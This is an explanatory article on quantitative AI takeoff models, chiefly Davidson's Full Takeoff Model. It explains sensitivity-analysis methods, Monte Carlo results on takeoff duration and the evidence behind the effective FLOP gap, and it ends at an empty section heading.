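# What makes takeoff fast or slow in quantitative AI models: sensitivity analyses and their results

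## What do takeoff models calculate, and how is their sensitivity measured?

A takeoff model is a set of equations that simulates AI progress as AI takes over more of the work, including the research that improves AI. Its inputs are numbers such as how much computation it takes to train a given kind of AI, how fast research budgets grow, and how easily machines can replace people. The model runs forward through simulated time and produces dates, growth rates and, usually, a takeoff duration, which is the simulated time between two stated levels of AI capability. Published durations range from months to decades. Within any one model, the spread comes from the inputs, few of which anyone has measured well. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause it.

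*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presented one such simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which the research group Epoch AI coded. It builds on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that matches people, and when someone could afford it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), both the Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's later GATE model kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added the speed-up from AI doing part of AI research.

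Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a model built around three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour, computation and a level of automation. At every time step, the model calculates the size of the largest AI training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can now do. It then allocates labour, capital and computation across the tasks and calculates how much hardware and software improve and spending rises before the next step. Progress speeds up through a feedback loop, because better software makes the next training run effectively larger, and a larger run automates more tasks, including some in software research.

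### The main inputs

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. If researchers learn to train the same AI with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles with the same hardware. Davidson uses 2020 algorithms as the baseline and suggests, for illustration, that one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms may achieve as much as ten used with 2020 algorithms.

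The artificial general intelligence (AGI) training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. Davidson's central guess is 10^36 FLOP. For AI that can perform only 20% of those tasks, his central guess is 10^32 FLOP. The ratio between the two, called the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. This gap is central to the calculation, and he considers anything from about one to about eight orders of magnitude plausible.

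Returns to software research, written r, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Davidson fitted an r of about 1.25 to historical data, using what he calls a shaky estimate of how fast research spending had grown. If cumulative spending grows at 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency grows at 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year, and doubles every 2.2 years.

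The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as AI labour, can replace another, such as human labour or computer experiments. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose AI automates half the tasks in a laboratory. The people move to the other half, so output at least doubles, and the elasticity determines how much further it can rise. At an elasticity of two-thirds, which is equivalent to Davidson's best guess, even unlimited AI on its half of the tasks raises output no more than eightfold. At one-half, the limit is fourfold. In general, if AI has automated a share x of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, the limit is 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ).

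### Where the clock starts and stops

Davidson's headline duration is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. To count as automating a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks would be worth some $10 trillion a year.

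Davidson concedes that the 20% starting threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as driverless cars, might reach it, and 50% was too high because AI would already be transforming the economy by then. Moving the threshold would change the calculated takeoff duration without changing the simulated history.

Measuring takeoff differently would also change the result. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* behind Davidson's summary also measures the years from 5% to 20% annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The 5% is well above the recent 3%, and 20% is fast enough that people would probably struggle to keep up. But GDP can lag far behind capability. Factories and physical equipment limit output even when cognitive work is nearly free, and regulators or cautious customers can hold back AI that already works. The lag can also shrink as AI improves,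 in which case the economic takeoff is faster than the technical one. The same report also measures the time from when AI doubles the world's cognitive output to when AI multiplies it by ten. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, compared successive doublings of world output instead of measuring a duration. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

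Other models start where Davidson's ends. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and calculate how long it then takes to reach some later level of capability. This period can be much shorter. Davidson's median for going from 20% to 100% is about three years, while his best guess for going from AGI to AI that far surpasses people is less than one year. An estimate of three years in one paper and under a year in another may therefore describe two consecutive periods.

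Some models don't calculate a duration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. Its sensitivity analysis tests how the inputs affect that yes-or-no result. An input that strongly affects whether progress accelerates may have little effect on how many years AI takes to reach that point.

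### Distance divided by speed

For durations there is a simple identity underneath the simulation. The effective compute in the largest training run is a product:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. The time it takes to cross the gap is therefore

crossing time = (gap in orders of magnitude × ln 10) ÷ (growth in spending + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in software efficiency)

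Multiplying the gap in orders of magnitude by ln 10, about 2.30, converts it to natural logarithms, which continuous growth rates are based on. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and a combined growth rate of 1.0 a year, the crossing takes 4 × 2.30 = 9.2 years.

A continuous growth rate of 1.0 multiplies effective compute by 2.72 each year, not by 2. The *Takeoff speeds report* works through a case with a gap of six orders of magnitude, where spending grows at 30% and hardware and software each grow at 40%. These continuous rates add to 110%, which triples effective compute every year, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years. If 110% were ordinary annual growth, a factor of 2.1, it would take nearly 19 years.

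In the full simulations, the growth rate rises during the crossing because AI takes over more of the research. The crossing ends when the accumulated growth equals the gap, in orders of magnitude, times ln 10. If the growth rate starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.2 every year, crossing four orders of magnitude takes 5.8 years, compared with 9.2 years at a constant rate of 1.0. Doubling the gap to eight orders of magnitude would double the time at a constant rate, but with this acceleration it increases the time by only 63%, to 9.5 years, because a longer crossing gives the growth rate more time to rise.

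Most of the inputs determine either the distance or the speed in this identity. The effective FLOP gap is the distance. Budget growth, hardware progress and r set the speed, and the elasticity of substitution determines how much the speed rises when AI automates only part of the research.

### One input at a time

The easiest way to find out which input matters is one-at-a-time analysis, which changes a single input while holding the others at their central values and records the change in the output. Davidson ranked the inputs of the Full Takeoff Model this way, moving each from a "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, to an "aggressive" one. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanied his report, calls this a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. The method is common nonetheless. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic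 review across the sciences, included 18 papers from economics and finance and counted eight one-at-a-time analyses against five that varied the inputs together. At least 16 of the 18 papers dealt with nonlinear models, for which one-at-a-time analysis is least reliable.

A two-input version of the crossing-time identity is enough to show the trouble. Let the gap lie anywhere from 2 to 8 orders of magnitude and the growth rate anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4 a year. The crossing times, in years, are these:

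| Growth rate a year | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 26.3 |

One-at-a-time analysis covers only the middle row and the middle column. Varying the gap along the row changes takeoff length from 4.6 to 18.4 years, while varying the growth rate down the column changes it from 6.6 to 13.2. The method correctly ranks the gap as the more influential input, but it misses the corners, where the shortest and longest takeoffs are. The corners also show an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Widening the gap from 2 to 8 adds about 10 years when growth is fast and about 20 when growth is slow. Checking every corner is feasible with two inputs, which give four corners, but much harder with ten, which give 1,024.

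### All inputs at once

Monte Carlo analysis gives each input a probability distribution. It then draws a value for every input at once, runs the model, and repeats these two steps thousands of times to produce a distribution of outputs. Davidson used 10,000 runs and Tadepalli used 200,000 draws.

Suppose the two inputs in the toy example are independent and log-uniform, meaning that intervals spanning the same ratio are equally likely (a gap between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8). The median crossing time is then 9.3 years, and 80% of draws fall between 5.1 and 17.0 years. About one draw in eight falls outside the 4.6 to 18.4 years that the one-at-a-time analysis covered. The extremes in the corners are therefore possible but not very likely, and the table alone could not show how likely they are.

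A histogram of durations does not say which input produced the spread, though. For that the modeller has to go back to the draws and divide up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the output from its mean. The usual tool is the first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ,

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y) = 1 − E(Var[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

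Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output once Xᵢ is known, and Var[Y | Xᵢ] is the variance that remains. The index Sᵢ is the expected share of the output's variance that would disappear if Xᵢ were known exactly. To estimate it, the modeller can run the model on pairs of draws that have the same value of Xᵢ and independently drawn values of every other input. Any correlation between the paired outputs must come from Xᵢ, so their covariance divided by the total variance gives Sᵢ.

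In the toy example no computer is necessary. Taking logarithms turns the identity into a subtraction:

log duration = log gap − log growth rate + a constant

The gap's range spans two doublings (2 to 4 to 8) and the growth rate's range spans one (0.7 to 1.4). A uniform variable's variance is proportional to the square of its width, so the variances have a ratio of 4 to 1, and the gap accounts for 80% of the variance of log duration and growth for 20%. In the table, which uses the same equation and ranges, the gap's swing is only about twice that of growth (13.8 years against 6.6), while its Sobol index is four times as large. Both results are right, but they differ because the Sobol indices compare squared widths rather than widths. A ranking that reports only percentages of variance will therefore make the leading input look more dominant than a chart of swings would. The index also depends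 on the range as much as on the equation. If a modeller trusted the gap to within one doubling, the two inputs would have equal indices.

### Interactions and correlations

On a logarithmic scale, the two shares add to 100% because the gap and the growth rate enter as separate terms. In plain years, the gap accounts for 77% of the variance and growth for 20%. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between them, since a wide gap adds more years when growth is slow. When the inputs are independent, first-order indices never add to more than one, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes for models in biochemistry, and any shortfall comes from interaction.

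Interactions between inputs can account for much more than three per cent of the variance when the output is yes or no. Suppose progress accelerates only if two independent conditions both hold, each with a probability of 1/2. Acceleration then has a probability of 1/4 and a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If we learn that the first condition fails, acceleration is ruled out and no variance remains. If we learn that it holds, acceleration has a probability of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The expected remaining variance is therefore 1/8, so the first condition has an index of 1 − (1/8)/(3/16) = 1/3. The second condition has the same index. The last third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two conditions, so it is eliminated only when we learn both.

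Tadepalli's model has this structure because it produces a software intelligence explosion only if two separate rates of return both exceed one. Learning how fast algorithms become more efficient would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Removing the remaining 31% would require learning both.

The total-order index accounts for this by including an input's own effect and all the interactions it takes part in. For the efficiency input in Tadepalli's model it is 76%, and the remaining 24% is due to the other five inputs without it. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) gives the rule that an input is unimportant if its total-order index is close to zero. A low first-order index doesn't prove that an input is unimportant, because an input can have almost no effect on average and still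 determine the outcome in combination with another.

Variance is harder to divide among inputs when they are correlated. Davidson built several correlations into his Monte Carlo analysis. For instance, he assumed that if AGI takes more computation to train, the gap would tend to be wider and investment would tend to grow more slowly from a higher base. In the toy example, a correlation of −0.5 between log gap and log growth rate makes wide gaps more likely to coincide with slow growth, which raises the variance of log duration by 40%. That extra variance can't be assigned to either input alone. Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated sources of data. This keeps the indices easy to interpret but assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated.

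All of these methods also keep the equations fixed. Tadepalli names the compute that experiments need as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but the model has no term for it, so it accounts for none of the variance, regardless of how many samples are drawn.

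## What did the Monte Carlo analysis of the Full Takeoff Model find?

In 10,000 runs of the Full Takeoff Model, the median time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs and 12.5 years or more in another tenth. These figures exclude the 11% of runs that didn't reach full automation before 2100. The inputs reflect Davidson's beliefs in 2023, when he published the results.

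### The central case, with and without help from AI

Two more feedback loops add to the one in software research. AI that automates hardware research increases the computation each dollar buys, and AI that automates work in the rest of the economy raises world output, which pays for bigger training runs.

Human research effort also grows faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because investors in the simulation "wake up" to AI's potential. According to the report summary from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Davidson worked, the people and equipment in hardware research then grow about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of software researchers grows 25% instead of 20%.

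To see what the loops contribute, Davidson first estimated takeoff without them. In a simple calculation based only on rising human investment, the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once it can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. That averages about 0.5 a year, so crossing the central gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. The Full Takeoff Model gives about 12 years without AI's contribution, because it includes bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out. With AI's contribution, it gives about five.

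Most of that help comes after the clock has started. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AI contributes significantly to software and hardware progress, compared with rising human investment, once it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, and to spending on training runs at about 45%. Davidson starts the clock at 20%, so the measured period includes most of the acceleration and little of the slower progress before it. Starting at 5% would add years in which AI hardly speeds anything up.

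Davidson also compared central cases with different training requirements, pairing higher requirements with wider gaps. In the Open Philanthropy summary, full automation arrives in 2038 if AGI takes 10^33 FLOP and the gap is three orders of magnitude. It arrives in 2044 with 10^36 FLOP and a gap of four, and in 2050 with 10^39 FLOP and a gap of six. Multiplying the training requirement by a million delays full automation by only 12 years. In Cotra's framework, which assumes no help from AI and uses a slightly easier milestone, the same change causes a 19-year delay.

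### How Davidson drew the inputs

For nearly every input, Davidson chose a best guess, a conservative value that slows takeoff and an aggressive value that speeds it up. According to the Open Philanthropy summary, half of the probability lies between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the distribution is log-uniform. The best guess is therefore the median, and no draw can fall outside the range from the conservative value to the aggressive one. If the effective FLOP gap ran from one to eight orders of magnitude with a best guess of four, half of the initial draws would lie between one and four and half between four and eight.

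The AGI training requirement has a different distribution, which Davidson took from Cotra's report and changed in two ways. He raised the requirement by one order of magnitude because he expected AGI to be harder to train than the "transformative AI" that Cotra was forecasting. He also cut the probability that training takes more computation than evolution did, from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is about 10^36 FLOP. Epoch's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, states the requirement in terms of 2022 algorithms, while Davidson uses 2020 algorithms. He assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, so the two-year difference changes the requirement by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the input.

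Davidson made the growth rates of investment in different areas the most strongly correlated inputs. If spending on software research grows quickly in a given run, spending on hardware research probably does too. This widens the range of durations, because fast growth in one area is less likely to offset slow growth in another. Davidson says in the Open Philanthropy summary that he probably made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. The limits on each input have the opposite effect, because they rule out extreme values.

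Some combinations of inputs contradict what people already knew about AI. For example, a draw might combine an AGI training requirement of 10^29 FLOP with a gap of six orders of magnitude. AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks would then take only 10^23 FLOP to train, but the largest training run at the time had already used about 3 × 10^24. This draw therefore implies that AI should already have been doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work, which it clearly wasn't.

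Davidson handled such cases by keeping the training requirement fixed and redrawing the other inputs until the combination no longer implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Redrawing the requirement too would have counted the same evidence twice, because Cotra's distribution already accounted for AGI not seeming close. When the requirement is low, only a fairly narrow gap meets the 1% and 5% limits, so the procedure reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

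This is one reason the median run is shorter than the central case. According to Davidson, the narrower gap shortens takeoff from about five years to about four. Takeoff shortens by another year because the Monte Carlo analysis allows for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In that case, AI automates a large part of AI research before it can do 20% of the world's cognitive work.

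### The range of durations

The table shows takeoff duration in years from the main run, from a second run in which AGI takes less computation to train, and from Davidson's estimate, which accounts for factors the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Main run | Lower training requirement | Davidson's own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
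| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |
| 99% | 28.0 | 20.0 | – |

In the main run, a long tail of slow takeoffs raises the mean to 5.1 years, according to *Monte Carlo analysis*, well above the median of 2.9. The distribution is much more symmetric on a logarithmic scale: the 90th percentile is 4.3 times the median, and the median is 3.6 times the 10th percentile. The uncertainty is therefore better described as a factor than as a number of years. The middle 80% of runs span a factor of about 16, compared with 3.3 in the earlier two-input toy example.

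In about 15% of the simulations, crossing the gap takes less than a year. Davidson attributes these fast crossings mainly to two situations. In one, the gap is small and the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross most of the gap by buying or renting more chips. In the other, AI has already automated a good deal of AI research by the time the crossing begins.

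The published medians differ. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median duration of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, while the results page and Davidson's summary both give 2.9 years and 2043. The summary also gives two figures for the 90th percentile, about 11 years in the text and 12.5 in the table. These discrepancies may come from different versions of the simulation, since Epoch AI was still developing the model when it launched the site. The 2.9-year figure is better supported because it comes with a full table of results. The 0.7-year difference is minor given that the 10th and 90th percentiles are almost 12 years apart.

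The median duration generally can't be found by subtracting the median dates. In the main run, the median year is 2038.3 for 20% automation and 2043.3 for full automation. These are 5.0 years apart, but the median duration is 2.9 years, because it is the middle value of the intervals measured within each simulation. Subtraction does work for means. The mean dates of 2046.5 and 2051.5 are also 5.0 years apart, which agrees with the mean duration of 5.1 years to within rounding.

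### When AGI takes less computation to train

A median training requirement of 10^36 FLOP was high by some researchers' standards, so Davidson repeated the analysis with a median of about 10^31. In the second run, reported in the Open Philanthropy summary, the median date of full automation shifts earlier, from 2043.3 to 2033.7. The median takeoff time falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years, and the 90th percentile falls from 12.5 to 6.1 years.

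A requirement 100,000 times lower therefore shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. The effect is indirect, because takeoff begins and ends at levels of AI capability rather than at amounts of computation. A lower requirement limits how wide the gap between those levels can be, and AI starts to cross the gap while training runs are still small enough to grow quickly.

The training requirement has less effect on how long AI takes to automate AI research than on the headline measure, at least for changes within this range. The median time from automating 20% of software and hardware research tasks to automating 100% falls only from 4.3 to 3.7 years, and the 10th percentile rises slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7 years.

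### Davidson's adjustments

Davidson added about ten percentage points to the Monte Carlo analysis's probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, as he explains in the Open Philanthropy summary. He did so mostly because the model assumes that AI improves continuously, whereas he saw about a 6% chance that AI near the human level would jump ahead by the equivalent of more than ten years of earlier progress. Such a jump could carry AI across even a wide gap almost at once.

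He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because the model leaves out the time it takes to put AI to use in research, move people to other work when AI takes over their tasks, and gather training data. The two adjustments almost cancel at the median, which stays at about three years, but they widen the distribution, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th of 20 years.

Davidson made these changes by eye and described his probabilities as "massively in flux". The probabilities account for ordinary testing and gradual deployment, but not for an unusually large effort to slow AI down for safety reasons.

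### Other ways to time takeoff

Epoch's *Monte Carlo analysis* also gives results for other starting and finishing points. These are the main run's durations, in years:

| Measure | 10% | 50% | 90% | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| From 20% to 100% of tasks in software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
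| From AI doubling cognitive output to AI multiplying it by ten | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| From 5% to 20% annual growth in world output | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

Takeoff lasts longer in AI research than in the economy, even though research is easier to automate, because it starts earlier in research. The median start is 2036.7 for research and 2038.3 for the economy, but the median finishing dates are only 0.4 years apart. During the extra time at the beginning, AI is not yet adding much to the speed of research.

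The Open Philanthropy summary shows how sharply progress accelerates near the end. It gives median doubling times, in years, at four points before AI can automate all cognitive tasks:

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

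Software progress in the simulation accelerates little until the last few years before full automation. Software efficiency doubles only slightly faster five years before full automation than ten years before, but one year before, it doubles about every ten weeks. The median in each cell may come from a different run, so the rows don't describe a single simulated history.

Davidson thinks the model's growth rates for world output are too high, because it assumes AI is deployed as soon as that is profitable. In the model, output is already growing at about 8% a year five years before full automation, when the median takeoff has not yet begun. This may explain why Epoch's results page gives a 74% probability of "slow takeoff" alongside a median takeoff of 2.9 years. If "slow takeoff" follows Christiano's definition, which compares successive doublings of world output, growth from before the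 20% threshold counts too.

### Which inputs had the most influence

Davidson's ranking of the inputs comes from the separate one-at-a-time analysis that Epoch called superficial. The Open Philanthropy summary lists the most important inputs for takeoff speed in this order:

1. the AGI training requirement;
2. the effective FLOP gap;
3. the parallelisation penalty, which determines how much faster research goes when research effort doubles;
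4. returns to software research;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy;
6. how strongly the cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research;
7. how far developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving AI more time to think.

The summary doesn't give the number of years each input adds or removes, but other results allow rough estimates for three of them. Lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude shortened median takeoff by 1.2 years in the second Monte Carlo run. That figure includes the effect of the narrower gaps that come with lower requirements, so it doesn't isolate the training requirement. Reducing the median gap by 0.7 orders of magnitude shortened takeoff by about a year, as did allowing for AI research to be easier to automate. Because these changes differ in size and start from different baselines,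 they can't confirm the ranking, but they show that the fifth input is far from negligible.

The parallelisation penalty is less familiar than the inputs above it. When many researchers work at once, some of them duplicate each other's efforts. The *Takeoff speeds report* represents this with an exponent, λ, so that doubling the research effort multiplies its effective input by 2^λ. At λ = 1 there is no duplication. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers achieve only 1.41 times as much in the same time. With research effort growing at a steady rate, the equation for progress is

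growth in efficiency = λ × r × growth in research effort

With λ at 1, r at 1.25 and research effort growing at 25% a year, software efficiency grows at 31% a year. If λ is really 0.5, past researchers must have achieved the same progress with less effective effort, so r has to be 2.5 to fit the historical data, and the forecast is still 31%. The lower λ then matters only when research effort speeds up, because progress takes longer to respond. That delay can still matter a lot in a takeoff that lasts three years. But if the modeller lowers λ and leaves r at 1.25, the forecast falls to 16%. An analysis that varies λ without adjusting r could therefore overstate λ's importance.

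Growth in investment and returns to hardware research also set the speed of the crossing, but they are not on the list. This may be partly because hardware research responds slowly to increased spending. In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson calculates that if annual spending on hardware research suddenly starts growing at 17% instead of 5%, growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%. Cumulative spending drives progress in the model, and most of the simulated takeoffs last less than eight years.

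The ranking also covers only how long takeoff lasts, not when it happens. Trading training for thinking time ranks last of the seven inputs, but including it brings full automation about five years closer in the central case. A reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, found the model's outputs very sensitive to this trade-off and said Davidson should not leave it switched off, as he had in the draft.

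The same reviewer thought the gap was probably the most important input, which would put it above the training requirement. The reviewer also objected that measuring an input's effect only with the others at their default values could be misleading, and suggested averaging the effect of each input, and the interaction between each pair, over the possible values of the other inputs. Averaging would include the corners that one-at-a-time analysis missed in the toy example.

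The reviewer also suggested calculating the correlation between each input and takeoff duration across all the Monte Carlo runs. This would need no further simulation if Epoch had kept the 10,000 sets of inputs, but it wouldn't isolate each input's effect. Because Davidson made high training requirements tend to occur with wide gaps and slow investment growth, the training requirement would correlate with long takeoffs even if it had no effect of its own.

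## Why do the FLOP gap and the starting level of compute matter?

The AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap top Davidson's ranking. Together, they determine how much effective compute it takes in the simulation to train AI that can do a given share of cognitive tasks.

### From one gap to every share of tasks

The simulation's code uses a fixed template that divides the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, into seven equal steps. The requirement for AI that can perform 50% of tasks is four steps below the AGI requirement, and the requirement for 20% is seven steps below. The requirement for 10% is 8.5 steps below, the requirement for 5% is 9.5, and automation begins at 10.5. Between these points, the code interpolates on a logarithmic scale.

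With the central gap of four orders of magnitude, each step is a factor of about 3.7. The table shows the effective compute needed, in FLOP, for three combinations of inputs:

| Share of cognitive tasks | AGI at 10^36, gap of 2 orders | AGI at 10^36, gap of 4 orders | AGI at 10^39, gap of 7 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^34.9 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^34 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
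| 10% | 10^33.6 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 6% | 10^33.3 | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 |
| Just above 0% | 10^33 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

The middle column is Davidson's central case. The 6% row is roughly where simulated investors wake up.

A wider gap lengthens takeoff because the largest training run has to grow further between 20% and 100% automation. In the central case, it grows by four orders of magnitude in about five years, so an extra order of magnitude adds roughly a year.

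### Evidence for narrow and wide gaps

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson bases his central estimate of 10,000 for the FLOP gap, and his range of one to eight orders of magnitude, on eight considerations, none of which measures the gap directly. He weighs each consideration on a scale from one to five.

The main reason to expect a wide FLOP gap is that AI is much better suited to some tasks than others. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how language models' benchmark scores improve with training compute, and projected that models would need four or five orders of magnitude more compute to reach 90% on the hardest benchmark than on the easiest. Davidson reduces this to about three, because one of the benchmarks closely resembles what the models are trained to do and because newer training methods get more out of additional compute. He then adds two orders of magnitude back, because paid work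 is more varied than a set of language tests chosen to challenge the models of the time.

Different kinds of training also need different amounts of compute. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II largely by trial and error, took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early language model of similar size, took about 10^19. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training and others only GPT-1's, that alone could create a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess from all these comparisons between tasks is a gap of about five orders of magnitude, with eight plausible. He gives the comparisons a weight of four.

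Davidson gives a weight of only two to horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has improved it. If the easiest paid tasks need one second of experience and AGI needs a year, training a model of the same size for AGI takes 30 million times as much compute, a gap of 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson expects a smaller difference, more like ten seconds and a month, which gives a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

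Comparisons between brains suggest a narrower gap. A human brain performs perhaps three times as much computation as a chimpanzee's, or ten times if we allow for its better "software". Under the scaling rule Davidson uses, training compute rises with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train. If the difference between chimpanzees and humans is enough to cross the gap, the gap is about two orders of magnitude or less.

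Differences among people give a similar figure. Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. That again implies 100 times as much training compute. But both comparisons put intelligence on a single scale, and AI's abilities are far more uneven. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. Davidson also makes this objection, and his best guesses from the brain comparisons are two to three orders of magnitude more training compute.

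The other argument for a narrow gap is about how firms use AI, and it gets a weight of four. Suppose the economy has 100 basic tasks and every job uses 90 of them. If firms can't split a job between people and AI until AI can do 80 of the 90, AI will be of little use for a long time and then become useful in almost every job at about the same time. The gap would be small even if AI improved gradually.

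The state of AI in 2022 also limits how large the gap can be. The largest training run that year used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so if AGI takes 10^36, the gap must be smaller than 12 orders of magnitude. AI's small economic contribution tightens that limit. Davidson assumes that AI in 2022 could automate at most about 1% of tasks. Roughly every two years, AI's value was doubling and the largest training run was growing tenfold. Getting from 1% to 20% takes 4.3 doublings, which would put the 20% threshold above 3 × 10^28 FLOP and the gap below about 7.5 orders of magnitude.

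Because of these limits, Davidson's estimate of the gap depends on how much compute AGI requires. His best guess is two to three orders of magnitude if AGI takes 10^30 FLOP, and five to six if it takes 10^38 or more.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought Davidson was combining the evidence wrongly. The brain comparisons show that the gap is at least a certain size, because they leave out the differences between tasks. When several arguments each give a minimum, the modeller should use the largest one rather than average them. In his eighth consideration, Davidson tentatively infers a gap of about five orders of magnitude from how quickly AI improves within one domain, such as language or Go. The reviewer saw little relevance in this, because AI had passed the whole human range in some domains before entering it in others.

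Davidson's published estimate still relies partly on a weighted average. His own minimums include more than three orders of magnitude from comparing tasks and more than five from horizon length, so the reviewer's rule could easily put the gap above his central estimate of four. The case for four depends largely on the argument about splitting jobs, which narrows the gap and doesn't set a minimum. That argument fits Davidson's definition, since AI can "readily" perform a task only if firms can reorganise around it within a year. But the reviewer doubted that a narrower gap is a good substitute for delays in using AI. Although both shorten the measured takeoff, progress during it could follow a completely different path.

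### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP regardless of the gap, a wider gap only lowers the requirements for less capable AI. AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10^34 FLOP with a gap of two orders of magnitude, and 10^32 with a gap of four. With a wider gap, investors recognize AI's potential earlier and AI starts to speed up research earlier, so AGI arrives earlier even though takeoff lasts longer. In experiments with the simulation, Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three.

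A rough calculation gives nearly the same ratio. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, the rate in Cotra's projections, until investors wake up, and by 0.8 a year afterwards. Both cases start at 10^30.7 FLOP, the wake-up point for a gap of four. With a gap of four, the remaining 5.3 orders of magnitude to AGI take 6.6 years. With a gap of two, the first 2.7 orders take 7.4 years at the slow rate and the last 2.7 take 3.3 years, or 10.7 in total. The narrower gap therefore cuts takeoff from 5 years to 2.5 but delays AGI by about four years.

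If progress were no faster after wake-up than before, the gap would not affect when AGI arrives. The size of the trade-off depends on how much investment and automation speed up progress once AI is partly capable.

The result also makes the labels in the sensitivity analysis confusing. A narrow FLOP gap is labelled "aggressive" because it makes takeoff faster, but on its own it also makes AGI arrive later. The reviewer found this counterintuitive and recommended a reminder wherever the report or the simulation compared aggressive and conservative settings.

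### Objections to the trade-off

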